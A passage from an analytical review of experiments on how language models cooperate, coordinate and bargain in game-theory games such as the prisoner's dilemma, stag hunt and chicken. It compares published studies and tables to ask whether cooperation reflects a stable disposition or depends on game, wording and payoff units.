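| Gemini 3 Flash | Models and programs | 57% | 62% | 42% |
| GPT-4o Mini | Models and programs | 50% | 56% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | Programs only | 48% | 66% | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Models and programs | 40% | 50% | 37% |
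| GPT-5 Nano | Models and programs | 2% | 31% | 2% |

After the correction, the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 shrinks from 32 points to 12, and GPT-5.4 falls behind Haiku. The correction probably goes too far, because a partner that plays tit for tat cooperates more with a model that cooperates. It also leaves out the first round, in which Opus always cooperated. But the models still range from 2% to 49%, so the two designs don't fully explain the differences in this family of games.

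### Why coordination looks uniform

The games at the centre of this subject end up in three different categories of the battery:

| Game | Category | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (four versions) | Cooperation | The model's cooperative choices |
| Stag hunt (two versions) | Coordination | Rounds in which the players match |
| Battle of the sexes (two versions) | Coordination | Rounds in which the players match |
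| Matching pennies | Coordination | Rounds in which the players match |
| Chicken (two versions) | Risk | Rounds in which the model takes the risky option |

The coordination score also includes a game about finding an option that stands out.

In the stag hunt, two players coordinate if they both hunt stag or both hunt hare. In the standard version used here, each player earns 4 points per round when both hunt stag and 2 when both hunt hare. A model that always hunts stag and a model that always hunts hare would both get perfect coordination scores when playing copies of themselves. Models could therefore differ as much in the stag hunt as they do in the prisoner's dilemma without their coordination scores differing.

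Matching pennies narrows the range of scores further. One player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they don't, so their interests are exactly opposed. In equilibrium, both choose at random and match half the time. A high matching rate would mean one player was losing badly, so averaging it with the stag hunt score makes the result hard to interpret.

The matching rates also depend on the partners. Each of the 16 models in cross-play is averaged over mostly the same partners, which makes their averages more similar. The frontier models instead played against programs that always chose one option or alternated between two, which an attentive player can match almost every time.

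So the convergence on coordination may be real for battle of the sexes, but the pooled score can't establish it for the stag hunt.

The results for chicken are more informative. The supplement defines a model's risk-taking rate as the share of rounds in chicken in which it drives on, the risky option. The risk-taking index was below 0.09 for 20 of the 25 models. If the index is simply that rate, these models swerved more than 91% of the time. Their cooperation rates in the other category span a range of at least 48 points, whichever 20 models they are.

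Models that nearly always defect in the prisoner's dilemma apparently swerve in chicken about as reliably as models that usually cooperate, perhaps because a crash has such a low payoff. This is difficult to reconcile with a single disposition behind both kinds of game. Affonso does not list the payoffs for chicken, so one can't calculate how often a selfish player should have swerved.

### Trust and bargaining

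Across the seven developers' averages, Affonso's trust index and the cooperation rate have a correlation of just 0.09. Without Meta, the correlation is 0.79. Meta's only model in the battery, Llama 3.3 70B, has a trust index of 0.59, above the average for the Claude models, but cooperates only 20% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 has the highest index (0.66) and cooperates 70% of the time, while GPT-5 Nano has the lowest index (0.03). Seven averages are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the correlation depends heavily on this one Llama model.

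Affonso reports that models' cooperation rates did not predict how much they demanded in bargaining, and concludes that the two are separate dimensions. Demands in cross-play ranged from 32% to 51% of the amount at stake. Affonso illustrates the finding with models that cooperate 70% of the time, but those are the frontier Claude models, which didn't take part in cross-play. The most cooperative model that did was Gemini 3 Flash, which cooperated 57% of the time.

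The missing relationship is also weaker evidence against a common factor than it looks, because a model's concern for its partner may have little effect on what it should demand in the Nash demand game. In that game, both players get what they demand if their demands fit within the total, and nothing otherwise. If the partner demands half, a selfish player and a considerate one should both demand the other half, since demanding less would waste points.

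### The published factor analysis

Affonso also ran a principal component analysis on the battery. The first component explained 24.8% of the variation between models and the second 10.1%.

With 25 models there can be at most 24 components, so the average component explains about 4% of the variance. The analysis used five features per game, or up to 190 in total, and in random data of that size the first component would explain roughly 8%. The first component is therefore well above chance, which suggests that the models differ in some general way. The second is only slightly above chance.

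The leading component may not measure cooperativeness. The five features are entropy (how unpredictable the choices are), consistency, the first-round rate, the shift in behaviour at the end of the game, and the "dominant rate", apparently the share of rounds in which a model took its most frequent action. Only the first-round rate clearly separates a model that always cooperates from one that always defects, because the two are equally predictable and consistent and neither changes at the end. Affonso first describes the leading component as overall "behavioural intensity" and then relates the two components to prosociality and strategic competence, but the features fit the first description better.

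A direct test would calculate each model's cooperation rate in each game, including the stag hunt and chicken, and then correlate those rates between games. Affonso has published the full data, so anyone could run this test.

### Picking large numbers

A habit unrelated to cooperation can also produce a common factor. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models on six games, each with two groups of five players. Players usually answered with a number from 0 to 10.

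In the weakest-link game, which resembles a stag hunt with ten players, each player chooses an effort and earns twice the lowest effort in the group, minus their own. Everyone does best if all choose 10, but if one player chooses 0, anyone who chose 10 loses 10. In the common-pool game, each player takes up to 10 units from a shared stock of 100, and what remains is tripled and divided equally. Each player always earns more by taking 10, but if everyone does, each ends up with 10 instead of the 30 they would get if no one took anything.

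Several small models, such as Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 1B, chose close to 10 in both games. They would count as highly cooperative based on their effort in the first game but thoroughly selfish based on their extraction in the second. In a third game, where the group had to raise enough money to avoid a disaster, they contributed about 9 units per round, although the researchers put the fair share at 1.25. Kumar and colleagues conclude that these models failed to distinguish between the games. If a battery contained only games in which large numbers are cooperative, the habit of choosing large numbers would produce positive correlations and a convincing first component.

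Larger models such as Llama 3.3 70B adjusted their choices more, but the type of game still mattered a lot. Across the models, 64% of results in the weakest-link game came close to the best joint outcome, compared with 2.4% in the public goods game and 0.5% in the common-pool game. Kumar and colleagues found no "uniform pro-social bias".

The same models then worked in teams on scientific data analysis. Their behaviour in the games predicted the quality of their reports, after controls for model size and general ability, which suggests that the games measure something of practical use. Models that chose higher effort in the weakest-link game wrote more accurate reports, but models that contributed more in the public goods game wrote less accurate ones. If both games measured the same helpful disposition, both relationships should be positive.

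The estimates for individual games need some caution. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, an increase of one standard deviation in common-pool extraction went with a score 0.65 higher, while the same increase in a version with punishment went with a score 0.52 lower. Such large, opposite effects from two versions of one game usually mean that the two measures are too closely correlated for the analysis to separate their effects. The results are better evidence for using several scores together than for conclusions about any one game.

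### Models from the second half of 2026

Results from older models don't reliably predict how newer ones will behave. In Affonso's battery, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while that of Google's Flash models rose from 8% with Gemini 2.0 to 57% with Gemini 3.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) covers two recent models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, along with a range of open-weight ones. Each model played copies of itself in seven types of two-player game, with two to ten actions. A score of 1 means the pair reached the best joint outcome, and a positive score means it did better than equilibrium play. Gemini scored 1 in five of the seven. GPT scored between 0.86 and 1 in four, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three, which were the prisoner's dilemma, public goods and battle of the sexes.

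GPT's weaker results fit the division between kinds of game better than they fit a general lack of cooperation. The prisoner's dilemma and public goods require a sacrifice, while battle of the sexes is mainly a coordination problem. GPT and Gemini stayed well above equilibrium in chicken, where most of the open-weight models scored close to zero. Some of those models did well in other games, such as Mistral 7B, which scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in the stag hunt and public goods.

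In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. They found that a model cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices correlated with its own as with a copy of itself. This agrees with the similarity experiments by Kundu and colleagues.

Other recent batteries were not designed to look for a common factor. *Coopshift* (2026) compares 21 versions of models from seven open-weight families at different stages of training, and averages six games with equal weight into one cooperation rate. This average is useful for tracking what training changes, but using it assumes that the games measure the same tendency. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) includes the stag hunt and chicken but not the prisoner's dilemma. Its other three games are two kinds of market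 competition and a contest over battlefields. No published battery seems to have tested the leading models of autumn 2026 on all the games needed for a correlation matrix.

### Training on one game and testing on others

If training a model to cooperate in one game also makes it cooperate in others, its cooperation in those games may have a common cause inside the model. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) tested this in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* with Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google.

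They trained it on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, mainly against a tit-for-tat partner. The prompt showed the payoffs and the previous round's moves, and labelled cooperation "action1" and defection "action2". They rewarded a "selfish" copy of the model for its own points and a "utilitarian" copy for the pair's total, and penalized a "deontological" copy whenever it defected on a partner that had just cooperated.

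The researchers then tested the copies on five games against a partner that moved at random, using the new names "action3" and "action4". The deontological copy still almost never defected on a cooperator in any of the games. The utilitarian copy chose the first action practically every time, whatever the payoffs. The table shows how much of the largest possible total that policy earns on average:

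| Game | Choices with the largest total | Share earned by always choosing the first action |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken | One of each | 90% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both first | 83% |
| Stag hunt | Both first | 69% |
| Battle of the sexes | Any match | 50% |
| "Defective coordination" | Both second | 13% |

Tennant and colleagues report that the utilitarian copy did better in chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma and worse in the three coordination games, matching the order in the table. It behaved the same way in each game, and its results varied because the payoffs differed.

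In the last game, two players who both choose the first action get 1 point each, and two who both choose the second get 4 each. A model that had learned to maximize the pair's total should have switched to the second action. The utilitarian copy kept choosing the first, so it had learned something closer to a rule of picking the first action than to one of raising the total.

Further tests also suggest that the models learned about labels and positions:

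- When the researchers swapped the meanings of the original names, the selfish copy kept choosing "action2", which now meant cooperating, and so appeared highly moral.
- When they reversed both the rows and the columns of the payoff table, the selfish copy chose the cooperative action about as often as it had previously chosen to defect.
- When they replaced the payoffs with a story about two flatmates cleaning, the copies' choices became closer to random, although they still leaned in the direction of their training.

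The deontological copy based its choice on its partner's last move rather than on a fixed preference, but its rule didn't depend on the payoffs. In the "defective coordination" game, following that rule means choosing the worse action after its partner does.

*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games are too similar to establish that the moral lesson generalised. *Pedagogical Games* avoids much of this problem by testing models in settings unrelated to matrix games. Training on purely numerical games reduced harmful actions in those settings by up to 35%, which a preference for one label can't easily explain. But the benefit appeared only after training on repeated public goods games, and only when the games' difficulty suited the model's ability. Training on pairwise reciprocity games, a family that includes the repeated prisoner's dilemma, did not carry over.

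## How much the same game varies with its presentation

If rewording the prompt changes a model's choices within one game as much as switching games does, then hunting stag but defecting in the prisoner's dilemma is little evidence that the model treats the two games differently. Earlier sections hinted at this sensitivity to presentation. Lorè and Heydari's results depended on the relationship between the players, and the results on the Barcelona grid depended on how researchers extracted the answers. Other experiments have changed a game's presentation on purpose and measured the effect.

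### Stories, numbers and bare matrices

Cobben and colleagues gave models their scenarios in three forms: the story alone, the story with numerical payoffs, and the payoff matrix alone, with the actions called A and B. Repeating identical prompts changed a model's overall score by about 1.6 points, so chance can't explain shifts much larger than that.

Across 14 models, adding the numbers lowered welfare accuracy in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken by an average of 10.6 points and raised equilibrium play by 7.7 points. The GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B each lost 15 to 30 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed, and Grok 4.1 Fast moved in the opposite direction.

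Removing the story had a much larger effect. The table shows welfare accuracy with the story alone and with the bare matrix, calculated from the published scores and shifts.

| Game | Average of 14 models | Claude Opus 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 50% → 3% | 98% → 0% | 84% → 8% |
| Chicken | 77% → 79% | 92% → 94% | 87% → 82% |
| Stag hunt | 59% → 48% | 70% → 90% | 84% → 22% |
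| Battle of the sexes | 46% → 23% | 68% → 11% | 44% → 9% |
| Coordination | 79% → 97% | 91% → 99% | 78% → 95% |

When the prisoner's dilemma was presented without a story, the models reached its equilibrium, mutual defection, 91% of the time on average. Twelve of the 14 models never reached mutual cooperation, including Claude Opus 4.5, which had done so in 98% of the stories. With stories, the models' scores varied more in the prisoner's dilemma than in any other game. Without stories, their scores hardly varied in the prisoner's dilemma but ranged from 1% to 92% in the stag hunt.

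The models' ranking on the stag hunt also changes with the presentation. Llama 3.3 70B scored 14 points above Claude Opus 4.5 with stories and 68 points below it without them. Across the 14 models, the correlation between stag hunt scores with and without a story was only 0.19, but with so few models the 95% interval runs from −0.38 to 0.65. Without Meta's two models, the correlation was 0.58. The correlation between the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, both told as stories, was 0.54. So for predicting a model's score on a game, its score on the same game in another form may be no more useful than its score on a different game in the same form.

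Cobben and colleagues conclude that most models become more "Nash rational" without the context. This conclusion fits the prisoner's dilemma but not chicken, where eight of the models scored between 92% and 94% on the bare matrices. A pair that always swerved would score 94%, but mutual swerving is not an equilibrium. Choosing the action with the highest average payoff would explain the results in both games, since that rule usually favours swerving when a crash has a very low payoff. The same rule could explain much of Qwen's play on the Barcelona grid.

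The results from the bare matrices also support the earlier suggestion that something in the battle of the sexes stories points both sides to the same option. Without the stories, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 matched only 11% of the time, probably because each chose its own favourite. This conflict doesn't arise in pure coordination, where both can pick action A.

Testing a weak model on bare payoff matrices can give misleading results, and Llama 3.2 3B is an example. It always defected in the prisoner's dilemma, almost always chose hare in the stag hunt, matched perfectly in the coordination game and never reached the best outcome in the harmony game. Always picking the same label would produce all four results, so they aren't good evidence that the model is selfish or good at coordinating.

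One could reasonably object that the story is more than presentation, because it can add consequences that the payoffs leave out. In one of the prisoner's dilemmas, two psychiatrists running a drug trial each decide whether to explain the risks to patients fully or cut corners to recruit faster. The payoffs count only what happens to the psychiatrists. A model may recommend full consent because of the risks to patients, who are absent when the researchers remove the story. A considerate adviser could therefore sensibly answer the two versions differently, even though they have the same matrix. This objection doesn't apply to the order of the options or the units of the payoffs.

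### The order of the options

In pure coordination games, Cobben and colleagues also shuffled the order in which the options appeared. Eleven models matched in 85% of the scenarios with the original order and 75% with the shuffled one, a drop of 10.5 points. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped only 3 to 6 points. Qwen3 30B dropped 21 points, and GPT-4o dropped 18 to 52%, about the rate expected if both players chose at random.

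Picking the first option is a good way to coordinate if both players see the same order. The shuffled test is more demanding because a model must find an option that stands out for some other reason, which GPT-4o apparently couldn't do. The researchers ran this test only for coordination games, so it doesn't show how much order affects the other games.

### The same payoffs in different units

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number doesn't change the order of the payoffs, the best replies or the equilibria. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used this fact to test whether a cooperation rate is a stable property of a model.

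The researchers started from a prisoner's dilemma with penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10, told as the usual story of two suspects, and multiplied the penalties by each of ten numbers from 0.01 to 1,000. Six models played ten-round games against copies of themselves in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. The researchers also told each agent it was cooperative or selfish. Ten repeats of every combination made 12,000 pairs. The main analysis covers 10,000 pairs from five models and leaves out Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was available only as a preview.

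| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | 24 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | 19 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 58% | 65% | 7 |

Chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 5 points between the highest and lowest of the ten averages, so the effect on the last three models is small, although statistically significant. The effect on Grok is very large. It was the least cooperative of the five models in the main analysis when the multiplier was 0.01 and the most cooperative when it was 2.

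Higher stakes don't seem to explain the changes. Grok cooperated 88% of the time when the multiplier was 10, 65% when it was 100 and 87% when it was 1,000, which is hard to explain by any attitude to stakes. Most of the large changes came with small multipliers, where the penalties were fractions. The models also moved in different directions, so the average over all five varied by only 15 points and wasn't a good description of any of them.

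Telling the models that they were cooperative or selfish had some odd effects. Qwen cooperated 7% of the time when told it was cooperative and 80% when told it was selfish. When no penalty was greater than 1, all five models in the main analysis cooperated more when told they were selfish. Han and colleagues suggest that Qwen and Grok may have taken cooperation to mean cooperating with the police rather than with the other suspect.

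The models may also sometimes misread the penalties as rewards. With these numbers, this mistake turns the game into another prisoner's dilemma with the two actions swapped, so a selfish agent would choose the option the researchers count as cooperative. The Arabic and Chinese prompts make the mistake easier, because they list penalties but instruct the agent to maximise its reward. Han and colleagues did not test whether the models understood the game, so some of the apparent changes in cooperation may instead be changes in how a model read the numbers.

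An earlier study by many of the same researchers, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), found similar effects in older models. It used the same game with three payoff multipliers (0.1, 1 and 10) in English and Vietnamese. GPT-4o became more selfish as the payoffs shrank, Mistral Large became less selfish, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no clear trend. The researchers suspected that Claude was maximising its penalties in Vietnamese when the multiplier was 0.1, the kind of misreading described above.

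Both studies used only one two-player game, the prisoner's dilemma. They show that models' choices in that game can vary a great deal with the units used, but not whether choices in the stag hunt and chicken vary as much.

### Seven models in two studies

Seven of the models that Cobben and colleagues tested also appear in Felipe Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which used repeated games with stated payoffs and no story. If both studies measure the same disposition, they should rank the models similarly.

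The table gives the share of individual choices that were cooperative. The figures for Cobben and colleagues are estimates based on how often both sides cooperated and how often both defected in the prisoner's dilemma. Affonso's figures are averages across ten cooperation games.

| Model | One round, bare payoffs (Cobben) | Repeated, bare payoffs (Affonso) | One round, story (Cobben) |
|---|---|---|---|
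| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 70% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 69% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 57% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not tested | 56% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | 20% | 89% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 6% | 76% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0% | 1.5% | 65% |

The last two columns have a correlation of about −0.1. Seven models are too few to estimate it precisely, but the ranking in one study is clearly a poor guide to the ranking in the other. Gemini 3 Pro looks cooperative and GPT-5 Nano thoroughly uncooperative in Affonso's results, but in the scenario results GPT-5 Nano reached mutual cooperation in 49% of the prisoner's dilemmas and Gemini 3 Pro in 9%.

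Gemini 3 Pro seems to cooperate when cooperation can earn something later, which may explain its low score in the scenarios. In Affonso's round-by-round figures, which cover 61 games, it cooperated 87% of the time in the first round, 54% in the ninth and 0% in the tenth, the known final round. It also mostly defected in the one-round scenarios, where there are no later rounds either.

For GPT-5 Nano, the story is the more likely explanation. Affonso's prompts contained no story, and in tests by Cobben and colleagues, the model's mutual cooperation rose from zero with the bare matrix to 49% with stories. GPT-5 Mini and Llama 3.3 70B followed the same pattern, and repetition without a story produced little cooperation in any of the three models.

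Claude Opus 4.5 cooperates at a high rate in both studies, which seems to be the best evidence that a model's tendency to cooperate can persist when the presentation changes. It also cooperated 56% of the time in Affonso's last round, where people typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time. Affonso suggests that the frontier Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may just not reason backwards from the end.

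The bare one-round game is evidence against the first reading, that Claude values cooperation for its own sake. If it did, it should sometimes cooperate even with no story and no future rounds, but it defected every time. Its last-round behaviour may just be reciprocity that continued to the end. Over all rounds, Claude cooperated 90% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4% after its partner had defected. Those rates would produce roughly the 56% cooperation seen in the last round if about 60% of its partners had cooperated in round nine.

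All of these explanations are inferred from two studies that differ in many ways. The models gave advice in one study and played for themselves in the other, and their partners and some of the games differed too. Cobben and colleagues turned on extended reasoning where they could, whereas Affonso ran these seven models without it. Affonso had planned to test cover stories and different goals but did not run those conditions at scale. Nobody seems to have tested these models on a repeated game told as a story.

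### Separating the effects

A better experiment would give the same models every game in every wording. Each game would need several payoff matrices, so that a quirk of one matrix, such as an unusually low payoff for crashing in chicken, isn't mistaken for a property of the game. Each matrix would appear in several wordings: with and without a story, with and without numbers, in different units, and with the labels and the order of the options shuffled. Half the runs could be one-shot games and half repeated games. Each combination would need enough runs to measure the noise.

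Some of the variation in cooperation rates comes from the game or the wording alone, as when every model cooperates less in the prisoner's dilemma. This shifts all the models together, so it doesn't affect how they compare. The other parts of the variation are differences between models, and the data from Cobben and colleagues give a rough first estimate of their sizes. The last column uses the scores of 13 models in the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt, with stories and with bare matrices (Llama 3.2 3B is left out because it seems to have been picking a label).

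| Part | What it means if it is large | Rough share |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Some models cooperate more in every game and wording | 14% |
| Model and game | Models differ from game to game, and the differences survive rewording | 29% |
| Model and wording | Some models respond more to the wording, whatever the game | 14% |
| Model, game and wording together | The ranking within a game changes when the wording does | 44% |

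On these figures, a model's score in one game and wording would correlate at only about 0.14 with its score in a different game and wording. Chance contributes little to the last row, since each score averages hundreds of scenarios. The differences between games that persist across wordings are about twice as large as the general tendency, but smaller than those specific to one combination of game and wording.

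The shares are very uncertain. They come from 13 models and only two wordings. Those wordings are very different, so the model's share would probably be larger with milder changes. Putting the small Llama model back reduces the general tendency to about 2%. The scores also measure a pair's success, not individual choices.

Han and colleagues split the variation in average cooperation rates in this way within a single game, across five models, ten scales and five languages. The model alone accounted for 45% of the variation. Differences in how the models responded to scale accounted for another 18%, and differences in how they responded to language for 17%. Scale and language by themselves accounted for only 6% and 2%.

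Extending that design to more games would be inexpensive. Han and colleagues collected 40,000 decisions from each model, which at list prices cost from about $4 for GPT-5.4 Nano to $67 for Grok 4.20.
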